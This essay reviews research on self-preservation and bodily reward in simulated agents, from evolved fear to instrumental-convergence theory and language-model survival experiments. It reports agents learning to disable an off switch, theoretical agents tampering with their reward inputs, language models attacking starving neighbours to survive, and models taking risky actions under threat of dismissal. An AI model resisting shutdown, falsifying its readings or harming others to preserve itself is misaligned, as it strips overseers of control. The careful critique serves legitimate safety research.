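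The birth and death formulas show how a taste for places near the pitfalls can spread. In a crowded safe area, an agent might hold 10 units of energy. At that level it is about 27 times as likely to die as to give birth, so it leaves 0.04 offspring on average. Near the pitfalls, it might hold 20 units, enough to leave about 12 offspring if the pitfalls were absent. Even if pitfalls cause 92 per cent of deaths at that level, it still leaves one offspring on average and so replaces itself. These figures assume constant energy, but they show that a population can fail to evolve a fear of something that causes most of its deaths.

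Two other explanations for the missing fear can be ruled out. Losing 50 units of energy is nearly always lethal here, so the harm is not too mild to matter. Learning to avoid pitfalls within a lifetime would make an inherited fear unnecessary, but agents can't learn this because the reward formula has no term for lost energy. Most agents would die from a fall, and the rare one with enough energy to survive would receive no penalty for it.

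Fear of pitfalls may have failed to evolve because pitfalls don't chase prey. The predators that hunted badly are evidence against this, since prey feared them more consistently than they feared skilled hunters. But even a clumsy predator moves, so food doesn't build up around it for long. Replacing predators with pitfalls changed the pursuit, the distribution of food and the amount of killing all at once, so the comparison cannot separate these causes. Two further controls would help. In one, pitfalls would occasionally move to random places, so they still wouldn't chase prey, but food could no longer build up around them. In the other, pitfalls would stay in place and the experimenters would remove the surplus food around them. If fear evolved in both cases, the surplus food was probably what had prevented it.

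### What five runs can support

Each of these experiments contains a very large number of agents, but the agents in one run are related. If an early ancestor happened to like predators, its descendants may like them only because they inherited the trait. Each setting therefore provides five independent observations of the direction in which a weight evolves, one from each run.

If selection had no effect on a weight, and each run were equally likely to end with it positive or negative, all five runs would agree on its sign about one time in 16, and at least four would agree more than a third of the time. An outcome that occurs in 45 per cent of runs would be absent from all five about one time in 20. Five seeds can therefore reveal a strong and consistent effect, but they give only a rough idea of how often a less reliable outcome occurs.

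Chance can also change the weights a lot in this design. Most mutations change a weight by less than 0.5, but about one in 100 changes it by more than 4, a fifth of the permitted range. Over many generations, a weight with no effect on survival could drift far from zero, so a large weight in one run is not enough to show that selection favoured it.

The increase in the reward for eating is the best-supported result. It occurred in both species, and the 2024 study also found it without predators. The increase in fear with larger mouths is plausible and has a clear explanation, but the evidence comes from comparing small groups of runs. The order in which social reward and fear evolved is even less certain, because it relies on family trees reconstructed from five runs and did not hold for predators that hunted badly. Kanagawa and Doya also fitted curves relating each weight to an agent's number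 of offspring. These curves treat relatives as separate cases, so the margins of error are probably too small.

More runs would reduce the role of chance, but the results would still depend on the designers' choice of the four things that can bring reward. Evolution can set the size and sign of each weight, but it cannot add a term. There is no weight for hunger, so a starving prey gets the same reward from a meal as a well-fed one, although prey can sense their own energy. There is no weight for injury either, so no prey can evolve pain. If there were a term for lost energy, and a pitfall took less energy than a prey usually holds, survivors could learn to stay away, and selection might favour a dislike of injury over a fear of one particular sight. The prey's sensors also face forward, so prey cannot evolve a fear of what approaches from behind. Kanagawa and Doya suggest trying other visual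 systems, as well as smell, which triggers fear in mice.

### Passing on revised rewards

In all of these simulations, an inherited reward stays fixed for life, so a population can adapt its rewards only as fast as mutation and selection allow. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) presents a method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation). Each simulated creature inherits from its mother a weight for every component of its reward and an expectation of how much reward that component will bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions of both that it has revised based on its own experience.

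This kind of inheritance is closer to a parent teaching its young what is worth wanting than to ordinary natural selection, in which a parent's experience does not alter its genes. Bailey uses it because an agent with a fixed reward can only find new ways to reach the same objective, even when changes in the world have made that objective harmful.

The creatures live in a simulated three-dimensional landscape, where they eat plants, processed food and one another. They can die from starvation, injury or old age, but no part of their reward is for survival. In the experiments, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial reward had encouraged and did more of a beneficial one. It also responded appropriately to new objects that Bailey added to the world. He didn't adjust the rewards while this happened, although he had chosen their components and the rule for revising them.

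The creatures learn their behaviour collectively, so the experience of one that dies can still influence how the others act. Reward weights pass only from parent to offspring, so a creature that dies before it breeds passes on no revision to them. The next generation's rewards can therefore reflect the danger of a deadly object only through parents that encountered it and survived, or through selection against creatures that it killed.

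## What counts as evidence of self-preservation

An agent in Yoshida's grid avoids poison because poison lowers its reward. Toda's fungus-eater eats only so that it can go on mining, and some of Ackley and Littman's agents flee carnivores because they inherited the habit. All three keep themselves alive for different reasons, which determine what each will do when circumstances change.

### Four sources of the same behaviour

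Self-preservation can come from at least four sources. The designer may have put survival, or a bodily condition that survival depends on, into the reward. The agent may have to stay alive to collect some other reward. Selection may have favoured ancestors that stayed alive. A *language model*, a program that learns to continue text, may reproduce what people have written about danger and death.

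The table shows which changes should remove the behaviour in each case and which should leave it in place.

| Source | Removes the behaviour | Leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| survival is in the reward | taking the bodily term out of the reward and retraining | removing all other rewards |
| survival is a means to later reward | leaving nothing to earn later, or paying the same reward after death | changing the body without affecting future earnings |
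| survival was selected for | many generations in which early death does not reduce offspring | a change to the consequences of death within one lifetime |
| the agent copies human text | describing the same rules without words for life and death | removing the consequences but keeping the words |

For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per step for carrying parcels. Its battery will last four more steps, and recharging takes two steps, during which it earns nothing. If the run has 100 steps left, the robot should recharge whether it is rewarded for charge or only for parcels. If the run ends in three steps, a robot rewarded only for parcels should keep working, because recharging would lose it 2 points and gain it nothing. A robot with a homeostatic reward for charge should still recharge if the fall in drive is worth more than 2 points, so only the short run can distinguish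 the two explanations.

This test works only if the robot can tell how many steps remain. A trained agent follows the policy it has learned, so it may keep recharging when it no longer needs to. The experimenter can include the remaining time as an input during training, or train separate agents on short and long runs.

Testing for selection takes longer. If prey are born with a tendency to flee, changing the value of death during one prey's life doesn't affect it. The experimenter needs a second population in which parents are chosen at random, regardless of how long they lived. Mutations should then gradually erode the tendency, unless the prey have another reason to flee. The same applies to an evolved fear that works through an inherited reward.

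Testing whether wording affects behavior makes sense only for agents that read. An agent in a grid world that receives its energy level as a number, such as 12, is given no words that an experimenter could change. In a language model's instructions, an experimenter can replace "energy" with "counter" and "you die" with "you leave the list".

The sources can also combine. Developers usually train a language model on human text and then reward it for completing tasks, so it may have learned both how people talk about death and that a task stays unfinished if the model stops. A single test can show that one source contributes but cannot rule out the others.

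### The instrumental argument

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself. One of his examples is a chess-playing robot. Nobody programmed it to value its own existence, but it can't play chess while switched off, so without special precautions it will resist shutdown. Its self-preservation is *instrumental*, meaning it serves another goal.

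The argument applies only if the agent has something to gain in the future, must keep running to gain it, and takes this into account in its planning or learning. The agent must also gain more by protecting itself than it gives up to do so. The fungus-eater fails this last condition where fungi are scarce, and its best policy there is to collect ore until it starves.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) formalizes part of the argument mathematically by examining which policies are best across many possible reward functions, rather than for one goal. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states and then stays there forever. One state is shutdown, and the other three are different ways of carrying on. If the rewards for the four states are independent random draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so a far-sighted agent will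 avoid shutdown three times in four. With 99 ways of carrying on, it will do so 99 times in 100.

The general result uses a symmetry argument instead of random draws. The argument covers every way of shuffling any reward function's values among the states. If carrying on gives the agent a copy of every option it would have after shutdown, and more, then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour carrying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues also define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across reward functions. A dead agent has little power in this sense because it has only one future.

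These results apply to optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. The comparison of final states also requires an agent that gives the distant future nearly full weight. "Most reward functions" refers to the number of possible functions and doesn't predict which ones designers will write. A designer can choose one of the exceptions, such as a function that gives shutdown the highest reward. The example also lets the reward for shutdown vary like any other. If death always counts as zero instead, the sign of the other rewards matters, as Martin and colleagues showed.

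Homeostatic reward differs greatly from a randomly chosen reward function, because an agent at its setpoint has almost nothing more to gain, however many futures are open to it. The instrumental argument therefore applies more strongly to an agent that can earn points without limit than to one that only needs to stay fed.

Trained agents may also fail to learn the optimal policy. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* describes a test in which an agent must reach a goal in a grid with an off switch, and can press a button to disable the switch. If the goal is worth 50 points and the switch stops half of all runs, disabling it adds about 25 points on average. An agent that maximises its points should therefore press the button if it loses fewer points than that by taking the detour. One learning algorithm, A2C, learned to press the button, but another, Rainbow, went straight to the goal.

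Rainbow and A2C probably differ here because of how they learn. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that interruptions need not distort what Q-learning learns, but that Sarsa must be modified for this to hold. Q-learning bases its estimates on the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including any forced on it by an interruption. Rainbow is descended from Q-learning, while A2C, like Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent actually takes. Two agents with the same reward in the same world can therefore differ in whether they protect themselves.

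### Tampering with one's own energy reading

An agent with a body acts on a reading of its energy. If it can change the reading without eating, it can earn a reward based on that reading while its actual energy runs down.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility in theoretical agents modelled on AIXI. They gave the agents a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. They also made each agent's code part of its environment, so that events could alter or destroy it. They compared four kinds of agent:

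- The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself the highest possible reward. As LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains, its utility depends only on its inputs, so the effect on the outside world doesn't matter to it.
- The goal-seeking agent has a similar incentive, because it judges whether it has reached its goal from its inputs.
- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next input, and the box can make that input trivially predictable.
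- The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because inputs that it writes itself teach it nothing about the world.

Once the reinforcement-learning agent has secured the highest reward, it can lose that reward only through damage to the code that collects it. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable conditions, this agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. Its self-preservation is instrumental because it serves to protect the reward, although that reward no longer reflects anything in the world.

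A homeostatic agent in the same position would behave differently. Suppose its energy is 40, its setpoint is 60, and its drive is the distance between them, 20. If it can lock its gauge at 60, and the reward is computed from the gauge, it earns +20 at once and 0 at every later step. No policy that leaves the gauge alone can earn more, because tampering removes the whole penalty for later drives. An agent that searches for food stays hungry for a while and earns less.

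But the true energy is still 40. If the agent stands still and uses 1 unit per step, it will starve at the 40th step with its gauge at 60. It has no incentive to prevent this, since each further step of life earns 0, the same as death. An agent that could set its reward to +1 per step would have a strong reason to stay alive, because with a discount factor of 0.95 an endless life would be worth 20. So an agent that can tamper may either neglect its body or protect it fiercely, depending on whether the reward has an upper limit that the agent can reach once and for all.

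In most simulations, the program computes the reward from the agent's true energy level and gives the agent a separate reading of it. Falsifying that reading would earn no reward and would keep the agent from knowing when to eat, so it should learn not to. A physical robot can measure its condition only through sensors, so its designer can't rule out that it will learn to falsify their readings. Saccharin reveals a similar weakness in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, although there the agent finds a misleading food instead of altering a reading.

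As a remedy, Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining what the agent values in terms of its model of the world, not its inputs. Such an agent would estimate its energy from its meals and movements as well as from the gauge, and it would predict that resetting the gauge leaves its battery empty. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems anyway. For example, he says that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

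An experimenter could also use tampering as a test, by giving each agent a lever that sets the gauge to 60 without adding energy. An agent with a reward based on the gauge should pull the lever. The fungus-eater should not, because a false reading won't give it the energy to reach the next lump of ore. Ordinary behaviour would not reveal this difference, because both agents feed themselves when food is the only way to change the reading.

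### Language models on a grid

The boldest claims about self-preservation in a simulated body come from studies of language models. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a well-known simulation of an artificial society, on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and it gains 50 from an energy source. It dies when its energy runs out.

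At every step, the program sends the model the rules, its energy, a list of nearby objects and its notes from the last three steps. The model replies with its thoughts and an action. No instruction tells it to stay alive, but agents on their own still moved towards energy sources and collected them. They gathered two to three times as much energy when they received objects' positions as coordinates instead of on a map drawn in characters.

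Two experiments tested self-preservation more directly. In one, an agent was instructed to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, the way led through poison, and the instructions included a warning that an agent that stepped on it would "die soon". In the other, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. They could share energy, or kill each other to take it. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the second experiment with an added sentence stating that the model was a player in a simulation game.

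| Model | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison | Attacked | Attacked, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 50% | 0 |

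Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives language models survival habits that can override the task. They also describe the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts.

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each is based on six trials. The appendix doesn't give the number of trials, but the published averages and standard deviations also fit six. In one cell, for example, agents shared energy 0.333 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials would produce those figures if agents shared twice in one trial and never in the other five.

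GPT-4o attacked in about five of six trials, but in only one of six when an extra sentence in the instructions mentioned a game. If that sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. Chance is a more plausible explanation because GPT-4o is the most striking of eight models. A score of 100 per cent is also uncertain, since six successes in six trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 54 per cent.

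The effect of the poison is better supported because it appears in several models. If every cell had six trials, the eight models together complied 45 times out of 48 on the safe path and 31 times out of 48 when there was poison. It is less clear what this drop shows about the conflict between survival and the task. Masumori and Ikegami do not define compliance, and the agents that always complied advanced about 6.7 squares on average in the poison version, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path. If the treasure was equally far away in both versions, these agents died before they reached it. An agent that refused to enter the poison would then have lost nothing, since it could not have completed the task either way.

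The models that protected themselves in one experiment often did not in the other, which also counts against a general survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its starving neighbour in half the trials, yet always complied when the path led through poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials when it was starving. Only GPT-4o strongly favoured its own survival in both experiments. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models are more aggressive.

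The extra sentence changed neither the amount of energy nor the consequence of running out, so a motive tied to the simulated body should have remained. But GPT-4o attacked less in the "game", which suggests that it was responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in. This reading is at least as plausible as the paper's opposite one, that the restraint is a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real instinct.

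The rest of the wording was not neutral either. The instructions listed killing as a way to get energy, and each agent saw its age as "steps survived", along with its parent and descendants. The model also had to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or "attack" alone, and preliminary runs gave similar results. But all of these phrases describe violence, so the check did not test a neutral description.

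A stronger test would vary the wording and the consequences separately, using four versions. Two would tell the models that an agent dies at zero energy, and two would say that its counter has run out. In each pair, the program would remove the agent at zero in one version and let it continue in the other. The models would need to see what happened to earlier agents to learn whether reaching zero led to removal. If attacks depended on the wording, their likely source would be human text. If they depended on the consequences, the models would be responding to the prospect of removal.

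None of this behaviour is learned caution, because the models' weights stayed fixed, their notes covered only three steps, and no agent carried the experience of its death into another life. A model that avoided poison did so because it had read in its instructions that poison kills.

### Later simulations with language models

Developers have since replaced all eight models, and later studies have used other tests. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) ran 570 simulations of 13 rounds each with 11 models, or about 52 runs per model, spread over several scenarios. Every agent received the same default instructions, which makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show how the wording of those instructions affected the results.

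The case study in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses the threat of dismissal instead of death. An agent works for a company and will lose its position if the company makes repeated losses. The researchers found that leading models may take risky actions under this pressure, although they do the work properly in normal conditions. But losses also mean that the agent is failing at its job, so an agent that breaks the rules to avoid them may care about doing the job well rather than keeping its position. Two further conditions could separate these motives, one with losses but no threat of dismissal and one with a threat unrelated to losses.

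The set-up of the 2026 grid worlds emphasises survival even more. In *MicroVerse* (2026), agents carry food, water and goods, and the first section of their instructions is titled "The world and survival" and is presented as everything they need to know to live there. Such an agent has a reason to look after itself before anything happens to it, so its foraging can't show that survival habits appear without prompting. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under survival pressure, assumes that language models can imitate people because their training text contains so much human behaviour. If so, imitation alone should produce some self-preservation.

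*You Only Align Once* (2026) placed 100 agents on a 20-by-20 grid for 100 steps. Each agent uses both sugar and spice, and starves if either runs out. Half the agents burn mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they need to trade, and either side can break a deal. The survival rate is the number of deaths from old age divided by all deaths from old age or starvation. Since an agent's survival depends on whether its neighbours keep their promises, a high rate is evidence more of cooperation than of any agent's concern for its own life.

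### Agents that overshoot their setpoints

When an agent's reward depends on its energy, the designer has already supplied the reason for self-preservation. Laurencon and colleagues write that their agent "intends to learn a policy" that leads to a stable body. It did learn one, but it was rewarded only for reducing its drive, so its success shows that the learning method worked, not that the agent acquired a motive of its own. We can learn more from how such agents fail.

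*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tests whether agents stop consuming when they have had enough. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid, and its score falls if it has too little or too much food. The paper compares a random agent, a set of handwritten rules, three standard learning algorithms and the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each learning algorithm had three versions, which trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. GPT-4o-mini had only one trial per test. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

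| Agent | More food is always better | Food has a setpoint | Wandering predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −3.81 |
| DQN (deep Q-network) | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | 19.00 to 19.16 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −46.44 to −22.12 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −49.22 to −13.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −67.25 |
| handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 18.19 |

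DQN and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfect at eating when more was always better, but did no better than random behaviour when food had a setpoint. The handwritten rules scored 8.20, so the task was possible. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best version of DQN improved to −72.91, still far below the rules. So a reward that penalises excess is not enough to make a learner stop in time. But the average scores combine hunger and overeating, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from consuming past the setpoint.

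The predators move at random, and one that steps onto an agent stays there until the agent moves away. An agent that stays on its food would keep getting injured, which may be why GPT-4o-mini did much worse than an agent moving at random. In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, the same model usually stayed out of poison when the instructions said it would die there. A single trial in a different world is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a language model's caution depends on how the instructions describe the danger.

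*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid so that poor navigation could not explain a failure. At each step, GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku received its internal levels and rewards as text, and chose how much to consume. Food was unlimited, and random changes raised or lowered the levels by a few units. If a level was too high, the model only had to stop consuming and wait. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

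With one internal variable, both models mostly kept it close to its setpoint. With two, each with a setpoint of 100, they often kept both close at first and then let one rise far above its setpoint. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels near 100 for about 40 steps, then began to consume too much of the second resource, and that level finished 227 units above its setpoint. In the most extreme run, also by GPT-4o-mini, the second level finished 10,978 units above its setpoint and the first only 3 above. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), an earlier summary of the same tests, reports that models usually did not recover once they began to overconsume.

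These runs show that the failure can happen in a very simple body. The researchers selected them to illustrate failures, so they don't give an overall failure rate. Some runs stayed on target until the end.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including that the models may fall back on maximising a single quantity or may copy the pattern of their own recent answers. The most extreme run fits the second explanation better, because the model seems to have been continuing a number series. From step 31, it consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units of the second resource, and despite a few interruptions it was still adding 5 at a time when it reached 325 at step 99. A model maximising consumption could have asked for a million units at once, since the supply was unlimited.

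The experimenters could check this by hiding the model's earlier answers, which it doesn't need because the current levels are enough to decide how much to consume. If a model that had begun to overconsume then went back to its setpoints, the cause would be that it had been imitating its earlier answers. Explaining what it did wouldn't require greed or concern for its simulated body.

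## How bodily reward differs from externally specified reward

A designer could replicate any of the homeostatic agents described so far using a reward table that doesn't mention a body. In the first worked example, an agent with a setpoint of 60 ate A at an energy level of 36, finished the step at 45, and earned 9 points because its distance from the setpoint fell from 24 to 15. The designer could write "eating A at 36 earns 9" in the table, add an entry for every other event at every energy level, and delete the setpoint. With four kinds of event (moving, resting, eating A and eating B) and 101 energy levels, the table would have 404 entries. The agent would receive the same rewards, so it would learn the same policy.

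Once an agent can sense its energy, homeostatic reward is an ordinary reward function of the state, specified by the designer who chose the setpoint. An externally specified reward can also be rewritten as a homeostatic one. Suppose an agent has an internal variable, "points still needed", that starts at a million and falls by 1 whenever the agent collects a can. If the drive is the distance from zero, each can reduces the drive by 1 and earns 1 point, just as it would under a fixed reward for cans. Some psychologists take this idea seriously for people. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield review theories in which animals compare their current internal state with a desired one. According to Yoshida and colleagues, they also suggest that people value money this way, with a financial goal as the setpoint.

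Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat a battery's charge as an ordinary state variable. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot whose battery is either high or low collects empty drink cans in an office. It gets 1 point per can and loses 3 if it runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose a search finds 2 cans on average, but half of the searches started on a low battery drain it and find none. Searching then yields an average of 2 points with a high battery and 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 with a low one. The robot should therefore search less readily when its charge is low, although a can is always worth 1 point.

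### Inside the body but outside the agent

Sutton and Barto place the boundary between agent and environment inside the body. The environment includes a robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. Reward belongs there too, even if a circuit inside the body computes it, because it defines the agent's task. An agent that could set its own reward would have no task left, which is why tampering with an energy gauge is so damaging.

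In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues divide the environment into an external part, such as a field, and an internal part, such as an animal's stomach and reward circuits. All of the animal's reward signals come from the internal part. On this view, a lump of sugar produces a reward signal only when the animal's body responds to it.

*Extrinsic* motivation comes from an outcome such as food, while in *intrinsic* motivation the activity is its own reward. Whether the reward signal comes from inside or outside the animal cannot separate the two. In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any food reward. Their motivation was intrinsic, although the puzzles were outside their bodies. Food is an extrinsic reward, but its appeal depends on hunger, which is inside the body. Singh and colleagues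 conclude that no sharp computational line divides the two kinds of reward. They differ by degree, in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproductive success.

Their review also shows that bodily deficits cannot explain all reward in animals. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. A homeostatic agent that tracks only energy has no reason to do either unless it expects to find food.

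### What changes when reward depends on the body

The table in the first example matches the drive function only while the body works as the designer expected. If an illness halves the energy the agent absorbs from food, eating A at 36 takes it to 40 instead of 45. The homeostatic reward drops from 9 to 4, but the table still gives 9. The designer could add entries for illness, but would have to think of it first. Homeostatic reward adjusts automatically because it depends on what the meal did to the body.

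For the same reason, one rule can cover objects that the designer never listed. If someone adds a fruit that supplies 6 units of energy and does 2 units of damage, a hungry agent gets a positive reward from its first bite. An agent with fixed rewards for A and B gets no reward for the fruit until the designer adds one. In a simulation, this saves little work because someone still has to program what the fruit does to the body. It saves more with a physical robot, because physics determines how much charge a new socket supplies or how much heat a new surface adds. Even then, the rule covers only effects that the internal variables measure. For example, a robot that senses charge but not wear gets no penalty for wearing down its joints.

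Need affects behaviour under both bodily and externally specified reward, but in different ways. In *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto describe a model in which a bird chooses where to forage each day. The bird starves if its reserves fall too low, and the richest sites attract the most predators. Suppose it is the last day of winter and the only reward is for surviving. A safe site provides a meal half the time. A risky site provides a meal 90 per cent of the time, but a predator kills one in five birds that visit.

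| Bird | Chance of surviving at the safe site | Chance of surviving at the risky site |
|---|---|---|
| already has enough reserves | 100% | 80% |
| needs one more meal | 50% | 72% |

Only the hungry bird should take the risk, although the reward for survival is the same for both birds. The value of food therefore depends on need even without a drive function. But a bird that learns from the survival reward has to discover that eating helps it survive, whereas a homeostatic reward comes as soon as the hungry bird eats.

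Homeostatic reward also favours stopping once the agent has eaten enough. Suppose an agent always has food within reach, gains 10 units of energy from a meal, burns 1 unit per step and dies if its energy rises above 100. It starts at 60. With a fixed reward of 1 point per meal and a discount factor of 0.95, its best policy is to eat four times in a row, which takes it to 96, wait until it reaches 91, and then eat every tenth step. Its energy then stays between 91 and 100, where one extra meal could kill it. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent gives so little weight to later meals that its best policy is to eat a fifth meal immediately and die. A homeostatic agent with a setpoint of 60 would stay between about 55 and 65, though it may fail to learn this, as the runs of overconsumption showed.

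Two further differences come from having a body, whatever the reward. First, a mistake can leave the agent less able to act later. An agent that mistakes B for A loses 15 units of energy, so if it uses 2 units per step, it has about seven fewer steps in which to find food. In the mushroom task, a wrong bite lowered the score but left the agent just as able to judge the next mushroom. Second, an agent with a body can die, after which it can earn nothing more. Both differences also apply to an agent that earns fixed points for collecting cans, if it needs energy to collect them, so a designer can give an agent a fragile body without giving it bodily reward.

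### Designs that look alike

Crafter, the survival game that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, gives the player a fragile body but little bodily reward. The player has levels of health, food, water and rest. If food, water or rest runs out, health begins to fall, and the player dies when health reaches zero. The agent sees only an image of its surroundings with these levels displayed underneath, so it has to learn to read them from the image.

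The reward in Crafter is

r = number of achievements unlocked for the first time + 0.1 × change in health

There are 22 achievements, including collecting materials, making tools, finding food and defeating monsters. Each counts once per episode, so a second drink of water earns nothing directly, even if the player is dying of thirst. Health has a maximum of 9 points, so the second term is a small homeostatic reward with its setpoint at full health. Losses and recoveries cancel. Without discounting, a player that starts at full health and dies therefore loses 0.9 in total, however long it lived, which is less than the reward for a single achievement. The player still has a reason to stay alive, because it can't unlock achievements once dead, but this reason disappears when no new achievement is within reach. Human experts earned an average of 14.3 per episode, so nearly all of their reward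 came from achievements.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, keeps harm out of the reward altogether. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the robot a reward for its task and a separate cost, usually 1 for every step on which it does something unsafe. The learner has to solve

maximise average task reward, provided that average cost ≤ d

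where a person chooses the limit d. Ray and colleagues object to combining the two quantities because the designer would have to fix the penalty for harm in advance. If the penalty is too small, the robot is reckless, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. One of their methods adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

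The experiments compared several learners on 18 tasks, with three runs per task. Results were scaled so that PPO trained on the task reward alone scored 1. In these tasks, the methods that reduced cost above the limit also earned less task reward. With the adjustable penalty, PPO's excess cost fell to 0.026 and its task reward to 0.24. CPO, which calculates a new penalty at every update, kept 0.78 of the reward but also 0.59 of the excess cost.

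The adjustable penalty resembles a drive because it rises when there has been too much harm, but it changes between rounds of training, not as the robot moves around. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per run, a robot that has already made 24 behaves like one that has made none, unless it can observe the count. The hazards are circles on the floor with no physical effect, so a robot that crosses one moves as well as before. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the hope of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An agent that learns caution from injury cannot do this, and the learners in Safety Gym also enter hazards while they train. Ray and colleagues therefore measure cost over all of training as well as at the end.

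Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for an autonomous machine includes an intrinsic-cost module, which measures the machine's immediate discomfort. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort so that the machine can plan to avoid it. Learning does not change the intrinsic-cost module, in keeping with Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent must not be able to rewrite its task. The designer could connect this module to a real battery or to something with no bodily meaning.

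Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, regulates quantities called stress, curiosity and confidence in an agent without a body. Stress is a running average of disappointments, meaning steps on which the agent did worse than it expected. It raises the learning rate according to

learning rate = base rate × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as stress increases, so the rate can grow to six times its base. In the main test, the agent earned fixed rewards for balancing a pole on a cart. After 500 episodes, Tiwari roughly tripled gravity and doubled the mass of the pole. The agent recovered within about 50 episodes, while ordinary PPO never did.

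By then, however, the ordinary agent's learning rate had fallen almost to zero. Tiwari also reports that an agent without the stress response failed, which is better evidence that a higher rate helped. But stress settled at about 4 after the change, so under the formula the rate stayed at its maximum, 5.997 times the base rate. An agent with a constant rate six times the base might have recovered just as well, but Tiwari doesn't report testing one.

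The table compares these designs with Yoshida's grid, in which survival reward came from a body.

| Design | Who sets the values | Does harm reduce what the agent can do later? |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Hafner, through points for achievements and health | yes, because an unmet need stops healing and death ends the episode |
| Safety Gym | the designers set the costs and the user sets the limit | no, for the hazards |
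| LeCun's proposal | whoever builds the fixed cost module | only if the machine has a body that harm weakens |
| Emotion-inspired signals | the task designer sets the reward and Tiwari sets the response to stress | no, because failure speeds up learning |
| Yoshida's grid | Yoshida, through the survival curve | yes, because low energy makes death more likely |

### Few direct comparisons

The obvious way to compare fixed and homeostatic reward is to train the same learner with each, using the same body and task, but few experiments do this. Pihlakas came close by training the same algorithms with and without a setpoint for food. But the two versions also measured success differently, so we cannot tell from the results which reward keeps a body in better condition. Chen and Chen's test cannot isolate the effect of the reward either.

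Both kinds of reward have been used in the game Crafter, but not in a direct comparison. Hafner trained agents with achievement points, and in a separate study, *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* used a reward that came only from the body. Hafner's measure would be a poor way to compare the two because it combines the success rates for all 22 achievements as a geometric mean, which favours breadth. An agent that unlocked the same five achievements in every episode and no others would score only 1.9 per cent, close to the 1.6 per cent of an agent that acts at random. A homeostatic agent could therefore survive all 10,000 steps of an episode with food, water, sleep and a shelter, and still score poorly.

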